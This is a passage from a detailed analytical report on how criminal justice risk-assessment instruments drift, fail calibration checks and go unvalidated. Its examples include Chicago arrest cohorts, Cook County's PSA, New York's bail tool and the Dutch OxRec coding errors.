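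The overprediction also remained when the researchers added neighbourhood census figures on poverty, racial composition, home ownership and homes with children from when each person was 9, 13 and 17. This is discouraging for one of their own proposals, to measure the social forces that affect a whole generation and include them in the model. A model trained on one generation has little chance to learn the effect of a force that affected everyone in it. With two generations, any citywide change between them, such as in lead exposure or smartphone use, could explain the difference equally well. An analyst would need many cohorts, preferably in several cities, to separate such causes.

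Leaving out drug arrests made almost no difference, but this does not rule out changes in policing as a cause, because police also have wide discretion over other arrests. According to the Vital City essay, Chicago's arrests for disorder fell by nearly 100 per cent between 1995 and 2020, while its drug arrests fell by 90 per cent. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same data that attributed about half of the gap between the generations to changes in criminal behaviour and about half to changes in enforcement. Changes in policing may therefore explain a large part of the prediction error.

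The researchers' simplest advice is to update instruments often. Many agencies wait ten years or more, as New York City did with its bail tool. More frequent updates would help, but the longer the prediction period, the older the latest complete data will be. An analyst predicting arrests from 17 to 24 for today's 17-year-olds has complete outcomes only for people at least eight years older, a gap already within the 6 to 17 years that separated the Chicago generations. Montana and colleagues also suggest giving recent cases more weight in training, which would make better use of the data but could not supply outcomes that have yet to occur. Courts and parole boards usually predict over one to three years, so they could keep their instruments much more up to date.

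### People who already have a record

The Chicago sample represents the general population, and most of its members had few or no arrests. The models were also built for research. Instruments used in practice score defendants, prisoners and people on probation, who differ from the general population in ways that could reduce drift.

The 2021 study gives some reason to expect this. About 5 per cent of the older generation and 4 per cent of the younger belonged to a group with frequent arrests, a difference that chance could explain. Within that group, the older generation had 35 per cent more arrests per person between the ages of 17 and 24, and drug arrests accounted for nearly all of the difference. In the whole sample, the older generation had 88 per cent more. This is weak evidence, because the researchers grouped people by their arrests, which makes people within a group look alike.

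Direct evidence comes from PATTERN, the instrument that federal prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending after release. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested it on 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. The AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, depending on the outcome, the length of follow-up and the person's sex. The institute's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for earlier releases, so PATTERN's ability to rank people by risk had hardly changed, if at all.

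This was a much easier test than the one in Chicago. The releases were a few years apart rather than a generation, and the people released in 2019 resembled earlier groups in their records and in how often they reoffended. About 45 per cent had a new arrest or returned to federal custody within three years. Predictions have little chance to drift when the population and the base rate barely change. Despite its good AUCs, PATTERN also overpredicted general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. The first versions had the same error, so it is not drift, but an AUC for the whole prison population would not have revealed it.

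An individual's risk estimate can also go out of date while society stays the same. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* describes OxMore, a tool that accounts for how long a person has gone without reoffending. Its developers found that predictions that ignore this time become significantly less accurate as supervision goes on. The people most likely to reoffend tend to do so early, so those who have not reoffended after a year have a lower risk on average than the original group. A probation office that keeps using the score from the first day will overestimate their risk.

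There is evidence of the generational change outside Chicago too. The Public Policy Institute of California studied the state's arrests for violent felonies from 1980 to 2020, which it chose because police have less discretion over these offences. People born in 1993 or later had arrest rates 20 to 25 per cent below those of earlier generations. The fall was smaller than in Chicago, as one might expect from a measure that excludes drug and disorder arrests.

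The California figures also cast doubt on age, one of the most trusted predictors of crime. The rate for 18-year-olds fell from 1,299 arrests per 100,000 in 2010 to 689 in 2019, while the rate for all adults aged 18 to 52 rose somewhat. By 2018, 18-year-olds had a lower rate than adults as a whole, reversing a decades-old pattern. The institute concluded that agencies need to adjust their risk tools. It is harder to say by how much, because these are rates for the whole population. Fewer young people now have a violent felony arrest, but those who do may be just as likely to have another. The number of offences per arrested person rose by about 5 per cent.

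Drift can also cause underprediction. The decline in arrests that shaped the Chicago results has since levelled off or reversed in many places, and a model trained on years with few arrests would underpredict if crime rose. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that American women are much more likely to be arrested for violent crime than they were a decade ago, so old estimates for women could be too low. It also notes that clinicians who rely on years of experience can become outdated in the same way. Replacing an outdated instrument with an expert's judgment may therefore leave the drift in place and make it harder to measure.

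### A good ranking with the wrong probabilities

The small Chicago model had an AUC of 0.669 on the younger generation. This is within the range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments in a review that *Man and machine* (2026) cites. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a court that tested the model on the younger generation and looked only at the AUC would have seen a fairly ordinary instrument, even though its probabilities were 89 per cent too high.

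A model's AUC does not show whether it predicts too many or too few cases, or by how much. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports on a model trained on 2016 data from an American health survey to predict severe tooth loss. When researchers applied it to later years of the same survey, its AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.850 by 2024, while it went from predicting almost exactly the right number of cases to predicting 27 per cent too many. On a different national survey, its AUC was slightly higher, at 0.868, but it predicted 26 per cent too few.

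Anyone monitoring a model that gives probabilities should therefore compare the predicted and actual numbers of outcomes, both in total and within bands of risk. The comparison has to use data on a recent group of people. Developers often hold back a random part of their data for testing, but that part comes from the same period as the rest, so a model can pass the test perfectly and still be wrong about the next generation. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* also argues for testing scores on a later population.

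How soon people can detect the error depends on how soon they learn the outcomes. Montana and colleagues compare their findings with Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu cases from web searches and severely overpredicted them after Google changed its search algorithm. Health agencies publish flu figures every week during the season, so outsiders could check the estimates within weeks. In Chicago, researchers had to wait until the younger generation reached its mid-twenties to check the predictions.

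## Can the recorded outcomes be trusted to test the predictions?

Every test of a risk instrument depends on official records, usually of arrests, and those records can mislead researchers in four ways. Police miss many offences, and more in some places than in others. People in jail cannot skip a hearing or be arrested on the street, so nobody learns what they would have done if released. Predictions can also influence where police and probation officers look, and therefore what they find. Finally, a court may respond to a prediction with a reminder, a curfew or jail, any of which can change the outcome.

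### Arrests depend on policing as well as crime

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people on probation reoffend at the same rate, with 300 people in each group committing one new offence within a year. Police detect 40 per cent of the offences in the first group's neighbourhood and 60 per cent in the second's, where they patrol more. The records then contain 120 arrests for the first group and 180 for the second, which are arrest rates of 12 and 18 per cent.

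A score built on these records will rate the second group as riskier. If policing stays the same, a later test against new arrests will show that the score is perfectly calibrated. But a judge who reads it as a measure of dangerousness will treat the second group more harshly for no reason.

If we ignore wrongful arrests, the problem for a person with answers *x* is

P(arrest|x) = P(offence|x) × P(arrest|offence, x)

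Arrest records show only the arrest rate, which is the share of people who reoffend multiplied by the share of those whom police catch. An arrest rate of 18 per cent could mean that 30 per cent of people reoffend and police catch 60 per cent of them, or that 60 per cent reoffend and police catch 30 per cent of them. Collecting more arrest records does not help to separate the two shares.

Changes in policing can therefore look like drift in behaviour. If police in the second neighbourhood cut patrols and detect only 30 per cent of offences, the arrest rate halves to 9 per cent, and the score appears to predict twice as much reoffending as occurs. Enforcement also changed in Chicago, so the old models were probably less wrong about crime than about arrests.

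More detailed data can make a risk score worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that designers should give an algorithm all the data they have, because it will ignore whatever does not help. In the invented case, however, neighbourhood alone has an AUC of 0.56 for predicting arrest but 0.5, no better than guessing, for predicting reoffending. A designer who tested against arrests would add neighbourhood to the form and make the score worse at predicting reoffending, which is what the court cares about.

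One partial remedy is to choose outcomes that depend less on police discretion, as the California researchers did with violent felonies. But violent felonies are rare, so a test needs many more people. Missed hearings are another option because courts record them without relying on police patrols, although the count still depends on how judges respond to an absence.

### No outcomes for people in jail

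When a judge detains someone, nobody can find out whether detention was necessary. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls analysts in this position "blind to the counterfactual".

An agency can test its instrument on the people whom judges released, but this works only if those people are typical of everyone with the same score. Judges hear things that the score does not include, such as a threat to a witness or an offer of a place to stay. If they use this information well, the people they release will be safer than the people they detain with the same score, and the instrument will seem to overpredict risk. The bias may be small if judges use the information badly. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) that judges seem to respond to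 "noise" as if it were a signal.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the judge knew. Those corrections usually give extra weight to the kinds of people who are scarce in the sample, but if judges detain everyone of a certain kind, the sample contains nobody of that kind to weight.

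Analysts can recover some of the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that judges differ greatly in how they treat the same type of defendant. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and two judges each see 1,000 defendants with the top score. The strict judge releases 300, of whom 30 have a new arrest. The lenient judge releases 600, of whom 90 have one. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the other 300 people account for 60 arrests, a rate of 20 per cent compared with 10 per cent for the strict judge's group. An analyst can therefore estimate the risk of some people whom the strict judge would detain, but still has no outcomes for the 400 whom both would detain.

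*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the same variation to compare a score with human judges, in a method called *contraction*. Here is how it works with invented numbers:

1. Take the most lenient judge, who released 900 of 1,000 defendants, 135 of whom had a new arrest.
2. Find a stricter judge with similar cases, who released 700 of 1,000, with 91 new arrests.
3. From the lenient judge's 900, remove the 200 with the highest scores, so that 700 remain.
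4. Count the arrests among those 700. If there are 75, the score would have done better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

All of these outcomes were observed, because the lenient judge released everyone in the comparison. The method assumes that cases reach judges at random and that judges differ in leniency. It also needs a lenient judge with many cases, and it cannot test a policy of releasing more people than that judge did. One weak point is that the method treats the 100 people the lenient judge detained as people the score would also have detained.

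A court could avoid most of these assumptions by releasing a random sample of the people it would otherwise detain. Persuading judges to release defendants they consider dangerous would be hard, and the sample would have to be large. If 1 per cent of those released were arrested for violence, the court would need to release 20,000 people to observe 200 such arrests, the suggested minimum for assessing calibration precisely.

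Analysts can also calculate bounds on the arrest rate that would have occurred if every defendant had been released. Suppose judges release 450 of 1,000 flagged defendants and five are arrested for violence. The rate for the whole group must then lie between 0.5 per cent, if none of the other 550 would have been arrested, and 55.5 per cent, if all of them would have been. That range is too wide to be useful. Assuming that detained people are at most three times as risky as released people lowers the upper limit to 2.3 per cent, but that limit is reliable only if the assumption is correct.

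The problem is just as serious for newer systems. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating an AI system in such settings come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve. D'Amour discusses new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who demonstrated them in a real criminal justice setting.

### When predictions decide where police look

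Predictive policing software estimates where crime will occur so that commanders can send patrols there. One such product, PredPol, models crimes somewhat like earthquakes, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted rate of further incidents in the same area. If the police go there and find more crime, their records raise the prediction again.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol to look for drug crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the simulation, which combined the city's past incident records with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. The software repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved well away from the estimated rates of drug crime.

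Ensign and colleagues then explained the loop with a simple mathematical model. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the crimes recorded in each. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only police officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

Suppose a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11 per cent chance. B should get about 52 per cent of the visits, but the researchers proved that its share approaches 100 per cent. B gains records slightly faster, which brings it more visits and therefore more records, while A has fewer and fewer visits in which to catch up. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting records and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the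 start, every possible split is equally likely.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues modelled two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the busier one should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols. When the records contained only crimes that police discovered, it got all of them in the long run. If reported crimes count the same as discovered ones and match the true rates, their formula gives the busier district about 60 per cent, which is still too high but avoids runaway feedback. In their simulations, PredPol itself still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. Drug offences are probably close to the worst case, because they seldom have a victim who calls the police.

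The proposed fix is to discard records in proportion to police presence. If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in one area and 10 per cent in the other, the department randomly drops 90 per cent of the incidents they discover in the first and 10 per cent in the second. In the simulations, PredPol's predictions then fluctuated around the correct shares. The fix assumes that officers find crime at a rate that matches the true one, but Ensign and colleagues concede that considerable evidence shows uneven crime reporting.

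The historical incident counts in this work were real, but the rates of drug use were estimates, and a computer generated all the later patrols and discoveries. The proof shows that, under simple rules, feedback can overwhelm the data, but it does not measure how far this happened in any police department.

Ensign and colleagues suspect that instruments for predicting reoffending can have similar feedback loops. A person with a high score may be tested for drugs more often, which reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, and those violations then count as criminal history in the person's next assessment. Developers of AI assistants face a related risk when they train models on user approval or on text that earlier models wrote.

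### Old predictions after bail reform

Courts can make an instrument out of date by improving their procedures. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson (2018) argue that many American bail instruments make "zombie predictions" because their developers used data from before recent reforms. Many defendants in those data got no reminder of their court dates, or spent days in jail because they could not afford bail. Defendants who now get reminders and quick release should do better than one would predict from the old data.

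There is good evidence that such reforms work. In a New York City experiment that Koepke and Robinson cite, simple text messages reduced missed hearings by 21 per cent, and messages with more information reduced them by 26 per cent. If the larger effect held, a group with a predicted rate of 40 per cent would have an actual rate of about 30 per cent. Koepke and Robinson also cite research in Harris County, Texas, which found that pretrial detention itself increased later offending.

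It is harder to show that reform explains the errors of a particular instrument. Colorado released a revised Pretrial Assessment Tool in October 2012, seven months before the governor signed a major bail reform. Koepke and Robinson compare the tool's predictions with later outcomes in two counties.

| Risk category | Missed court: predicted | Denver, 2014 | Mesa, 2014 | New offence: predicted | Denver, 2014 | Mesa, 2014 |
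|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 5% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 11% |
| 2 | 15% | 14% | 9% | 20% | 7% | 21% |
| 3 | 23% | 16% | 13% | 31% | 14% | 25% |
| 4 (highest) | 49% | 23% | 15% | 42% | 20% | 28% |

The predictions were clearly too high for the riskiest defendants, but the results only partly fit the reform explanation. Denver's rates of new offences were less than half the predicted rates in every category, as one might expect if risk had fallen generally, but they were about as low in 2013, the year the law passed, as in 2014. In Mesa, defendants in the lowest category did slightly worse than predicted on both outcomes, while those in the highest did much better. Overfitting could also produce that pattern, and the predictions would then have been wrong even without any reform. These figures can cover only people whom judges released.

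The PSA data give some support to the argument about reminders. Among people with the highest score for missing court, 40 per cent missed court in the development data and 30 per cent did in later validation data. Among people with the highest score for new arrests, the arrest rate fell only from 55 to 52 per cent. Reminders should improve attendance much more than they reduce crime, so this difference fits the argument, but it could have other causes.

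### How much of the Cook County gap is drift?

The errors looked much larger in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and adopted the PSA in 2015. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* analysed court data on people released there between October 2017 and December 2018. In the data used to build the PSA, 7 per cent of people with the highest risk score for violence were arrested for a violent crime during release. In Cook County, fewer than 1 per cent of the people flagged for violence were charged with one. For new crime of any kind, the rate in the top group was 55 per cent in the data used to build the PSA and 24 per cent in Cook County.

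The figures The Appeal prints for violence, 7 per cent in the development data and roughly 1 per cent in Cook County, suggest a gap of about sevenfold, not the "more than tenfold" it describes. A gap that large would require a Cook County rate below 0.7 per cent. Even with a sevenfold gap, a judge who takes the development figures at face value would be making a very large error.

Selection could account for some of it, because more than half of the "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. Suppose the true rate for all flagged defendants was still 7 per cent, judges detained 55 per cent of them, and 1 per cent of the rest were charged with violence. Then about 12 per cent of the detained group would have committed a violent crime if released. A rate that high is possible, since New Jersey, which releases almost everyone, reported 14 per cent for its highest risk category.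 But the detained defendants would have to be 12 times as dangerous as the released defendants with the same flag. In Cook County, the rate for flagged defendants was only twice the rate for unflagged ones (1 per cent against 0.5), and it is hard to believe that judges could identify dangerous defendants so much better than the flag did in hearings of about a minute.

Selection looks like an even less adequate explanation when the same calculation is done for new crime of any kind. If judges again detained 55 per cent of the top group, about 80 per cent of the detained people would have had to commit a new crime for the group's overall rate to reach 55 per cent.

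A New Jersey courts official suggested that release rates partly explain why results vary between places. New Jersey released 96 per cent of all defendants, Cook County 84 per cent and Kentucky 69 per cent. If release rates were the main cause, Cook County's rate of violence among flagged people would fall between Kentucky's 3 per cent and New Jersey's 14 per cent, but it is lower than both.

Some of the gap may arise because the two sources count outcomes differently. The development figures count arrests and the Cook County figures count charges, so an arrest that prosecutors dropped would appear only in the development figures. People released near the end of 2018 may also have had little time to be charged before the count stopped.

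The remaining discrepancy could be drift, but it could equally be a difference between places. The PSA's developers used data from other jurisdictions, so its probabilities may have been wrong for Cook County from the start. Alternatively, the county's chief judge ordered less use of money bail in September 2017, which may have reduced reoffending in the way Koepke and Robinson describe. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need outcomes for flagged defendants in the same county before the order, counted in the same way. Without them, Cook County is only weak evidence of drift over time, though it is good evidence that a court should check an imported instrument against local outcomes.

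### Models that change what they predict

Courts use risk scores in order to affect outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In its example, a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, and the high rate makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the effect as a distribution shift in response to a model's deployment. The shift in Chicago, by contrast, would have happened even if nobody had used a model.

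Let θ be the settings of a model and D(θ) the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case *z*, its *performative risk* is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that this one produced, so retraining it on those data would return the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that it would itself produce.

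Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a version with arrests, two equally large groups have arrest rates of 70 and 30 per cent when no score is in use. A score above 50 per cent raises a group's actual rate, and a score below 50 lowers it, by a fifth of the distance between the score and 50. The table shows the high-risk group, and the low-risk group is its mirror image.

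| Model | Predicted rate | Rate once in use | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before the score | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained once | 74% | 74.8% | 0.189 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

An agency that retrained regularly would end up with the stable model. Its probabilities would be exactly right and it would pass any revalidation, although the score itself had raised the high-risk group's arrest rate from 70 to 75 per cent. The optimal model pushes the two groups even further apart, which makes their outcomes easier to predict and so lowers the error. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes wanting accurate predictions from wanting to steer events towards a particular outcome. A court presumably wants fewer arrests and less detention, and this measure of error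 includes neither.

Retraining does not always settle like this. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it settles if the error function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model have sufficiently small effects on the data. A court that detains everyone above a fixed cut-off breaks the second condition, because a tiny change in a score can move a person from release to jail.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed that condition for cases where predictions affect outcomes but not the facts used to make them. Efficient algorithms can then always find predictions that are calibrated on the outcomes they produce, but those predictions may be useless. In Perdomo's example, everyone gets the same type of forecast. The actual rate is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 per cent and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster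 who alternates at random between 50 per cent and slightly more will be almost perfectly calibrated but will have a squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. A forecast of zero would produce a rate of 1 per cent and an error of 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) had already shown that retraining can lead to the worst model, and called stability in such settings a "vacuous guarantee of performance".

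Medicine provides a more realistic example than these artificial ones. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would help. They die sooner, the gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model's AUC rises. In the paper's simulations, the AUC of such harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

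Such a policy can also hide later improvements. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. If the technology improves, nobody will notice that it could now save those patients, because none of them receive it.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved a result about calibration that is awkward for anyone who relies on revalidation. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then either it changed no treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and courts have never detained everyone or no one, so it does not apply directly to bail. The logic still matters there: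 if a court gives effective help to its high-risk defendants, fewer of them will fail than the score predicted, and a simple check will count the court's success as the instrument's error.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model does good by running a trial in which some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to it and others do not. A court could do the same with judges, and compare missed hearings, new arrests and days in jail across all of their defendants. It would not need to guess what any detained person would have done if released, because it would be comparing two ways of running the court. It would have to count days in jail because judges could otherwise reduce arrests by detaining more people. Arrests would still undercount crime, but if the court also assigned cases at random, the undercount should be about the same for both groups of judges.

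## Why did the checks lapse?

Even flawed outcome records can be used to find bad predictions, but only if somebody compares the predictions with the records. New York City's courts used the same bail tool from 2003 to 2019. The Dutch probation service used a risk score with two of its formulas swapped from 2018 to 2025. In both places, the people in charge had the outcome data they needed for a check or could easily have got it.

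### New York's bail tool

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), a non-profit under contract to the city, interviews nearly everyone the police hold until a first court hearing. It scores how likely each person is to return to court and gives the judge a recommendation. From 2003 the score used six questions: whether the defendant had a working phone, a local address, and full-time work or study, whether they expected anyone at the hearing, and whether they had an earlier warrant for missing court or another open case. Totals ran from −13 to +12. CJA recommended release without bail for people with at least 7 points and advised against it for people with 2 or fewer.

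CJA eventually hired two research teams, Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, to replace the tool. Their 2020 report, *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment*, compared the old score with its replacement on about 70,000 cases from 2014. Courts began using the new tool in November 2019. The rates of missed hearings in the table cover only people whom judges released.

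| | 2003 tool | 2019 tool |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.670 | 0.677 |
| Recommended for release | 34.8% | 88.4% |
| Advised against release | 46.4% | 7.2% |
| Missed court, among people recommended for release | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Missed court, among people advised against | 20.0% | 34.8% |
| Advised against, among people who attended every hearing | 36.9% | 3.1% |

The old tool still ranked people almost as well as the new one. The researchers tested about 2,000 candidate factors on more than 360,000 cases and raised the AUC by 0.007. The problem was the old tool's recommendations, which were against release for nearly half of all defendants. Judges released some of these defendants anyway, and 80 per cent of those released attended every hearing. Among defendants who attended every hearing, the tool had recommended against releasing 42 per cent of Black defendants and 27 per cent of white defendants.

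Nearly all of the improvement must have come from moving the cutoffs, because two scores that rank people about equally well give similar results at similar cutoffs. CJA could have had most of the benefit years earlier by keeping the old questions and changing the number of points needed for release. The researchers set the new cutoffs to recommend release for as many people as possible while keeping the projected number who missed court close to the 2014 number. They set separate cutoffs for misdemeanours, non-violent felonies and violent felonies, because a single cutoff would have raised the number of people charged with violent felonies who missed court by 41 per cent.

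These are policy choices, and they have a drawback. The published rates imply that the old tool advised against releasing about 60 per cent of the people who went on to miss court, while the new one advises against releasing roughly 12 per cent. A city that worried more about missed hearings could reasonably have kept stricter cutoffs.

This makes the old tool weak evidence of drift. CJA wanted an update partly because the city and its justice system had changed since 2003, but the cutoffs may have been too strict from the start. The old form also gave judges no probability of appearing in court that anyone could check against later outcomes, and the researchers did not test its calibration. The new form gives an estimated appearance rate for each band of scores, from 93 per cent at the top to 42 per cent at the bottom. It also fixes a weakness in the old questions, which treated a warrant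 from fifteen years ago like one from last month. It ignores warrants more than five years old and deducts the most points for one in the past year.

### Seven years of swapped formulas

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. Dutch probation staff used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, mainly when advising prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people. Researchers at Oxford built it from the records of 37,100 people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch service adopted it in 2018, the developers tested it on data from 2011 and 2012 on 15,401 Dutch people. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and its predictions were much too high. The developers lowered everyone's estimate by the same factor and kept the Swedish weights.

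The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the tool in 2025, in its first investigation of algorithms, and published its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), on 12 February 2026. Inspectors read the program code and its version history and found three faults that dated from 2018. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so prisoners' estimates were too low and other people's too high. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when predicting general reoffending, which lowered the estimates for people with such problems. Finally, it classed prisoners held for less than six months as non-prisoners. This happened to cancel out the swap for them, so repairing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

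Other errors came from adapting the tool to the Netherlands. The service did not want to ask about migration background, so the software gave everybody 30.75 per cent of the weight for it, matching the share of the Swedish prisoners who had such a background. The Dutch test data did not record severe mental illness, so the software assumed that nobody had one, which made the estimates too low for people who did. The definitions of 11 of the 13 remaining items also differed from the Swedish ones. For example, the Dutch form counted volunteering and looking after one's children as having a job.

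The inspectors simulated all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers to estimate the combined effect. For general reoffending, the estimate was too low in 75 per cent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. The errors put 21 per cent of combinations in the wrong risk category, with 14 per cent too low and 7 per cent too high. For violent reoffending, about 6 per cent were in the wrong category.

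These are shares of possible combinations of answers, not of people, so a combination that no client has ever had counts as much as a common one. The finding that OxRec mostly underestimated risk may depend on this. Three of the form's four categories for time in detention are six months or longer. If the simulation gave each category equal weight, about three-quarters of its combinations described longer-term prisoners, whose risk the swap made too low. But the service also assesses suspects and convicted people outside prison, whose risk the swap made too high. If they are most of its clients, OxRec may have overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it. The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), went further than the evidence by stating that the risk was wrong in about a quarter of recommendations, because the simulation did not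 use any actual recommendations.

The Inspectorate did not examine how the errors affected staff's advice or judges' decisions. Staff's final assessment of the risk matched OxRec's estimate in 78 per cent of cases, but they might often have reached the same view without it. Inspectors also found 97 published court judgments that mentioned an OxRec estimate. The Ministry of Justice and Security's reply to Parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), argues that nobody can now establish whether staff would have given different advice, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. That is true of any single case, but analysts may be able to answer the question statistically. The service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, so similar people got different scores before and after the repair, and analysts could check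 whether the advice changed at the same time.

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (2026) that the errors arose in "how the software was implemented within the local system", without the original developers' involvement. The Inspectorate's findings support this for the three coding faults, but not for the treatment of the two missing variables, which came from the Dutch test that the developers carried out.

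The inspectors warned the probation service in July 2025, but the service did not pause OxRec until the day the report came out, seven months later. At the usual rate, staff would have used it about 25,000 more times in those months. In answers to Parliament (*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026), the government explained that staff first needed new working arrangements to keep up the quality of their advice. An agency that depends on a tool can find it hard to stop using it, even when it knows the tool is wrong.

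### Old data and wrong code

The age of OxRec's data and the faults in its code are separate problems. By 2025 the Swedish data were 16 to 24 years old, and the Dutch data used to recalibrate the tool were 13 or 14. Reoffending may well have changed since then, but nobody tested the predictions against recent outcomes, so OxRec is not evidence of how far predictions drift. Part of the mismatch between the data and the people being assessed also existed from the first day of use, because the developers had built the tool for Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects were a different population.

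The coding faults would have been easier to find. The formulas and weights were public, so a programmer could have calculated the risk for one invented prisoner by hand, entered the same answers into the software and seen a different percentage. This check takes an afternoon and needs no outcome data. The Inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to catch the error.

A routine comparison with outcomes might also have exposed the swap, but only if analysts looked at prisoners separately. Suppose 1,000 prisoners reoffend at a rate of 40 per cent and 1,000 other people at 30 per cent. With the formulas swapped, the software predicts 300 reoffenders among the prisoners and 400 among the others. The predicted total of 700 is correct, but the prediction for each group is off by 100. The AUC within each group could also look normal.

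In 2020 the Dutch MP Van Nispen came close to the problem with written questions about OxRec. He was following up a warning from the law professor Gijs van Dijck that the tool's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, and he also asked whether the probation service had access to the source code and whether the tool's margins of error were large. The minister replied, in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020), that the developers had worked transparently and published in peer-reviewed journals, and that a study had found the tool about as accurate as others of its kind. These answers all concerned the published formulas, which the software had been applying to the wrong people for two years.

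### Which explanations fit?

The wait for outcomes cannot explain gaps this long. In New York, the researchers followed each case until it ended, or for at most 18 months after the year of arrest. OxRec predicts over one or two years, so the first complete results could have been ready by about 2020. The Dutch government also had its own figures, because the research centre WODC measures reoffending every two years, including among people who have left prison or finished probation supervision, according to a government letter reproduced in 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026). The latest figures, for 2012 to 2022, are rather late, but they cover the first years of OxRec's use.

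Unfinished cases can sometimes give an earlier warning. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) reported early results for New York's new tool when about 60 per cent of the cases were still open. Among people with 8 points or fewer, only about 45 per cent had attended every hearing so far, compared with a prediction of about 50 per cent. That share was likely to fall further, because people with open cases could still miss a hearing. The shortfall may have been due to a new bail law that took effect in January 2020 and probably led judges to release more high-risk people. Even so, the agency could look into it without waiting for every case to end. Peterson promised a full validation study once enough cases had finished, which the pandemic had delayed.

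Small samples don't explain the lapse either. About 15,000 released defendants in New York missed court in a single year, far more than the suggested minimum of 200 for checking calibration. OxRec was used 43,500 times a year, which would also have provided plenty of outcomes. Sample size is a more plausible explanation for rarer offences. The Dutch service used Static-99R, an instrument for sexual reoffending, about 1,500 times a year and never tested it. The only Dutch test used data from 1995 to 2002 and measured how well the instrument ranked men by risk, but not its calibration. Still, if 8 per cent of the men reoffended, two years of assessments would include about 240 who did, which is above the suggested minimum.

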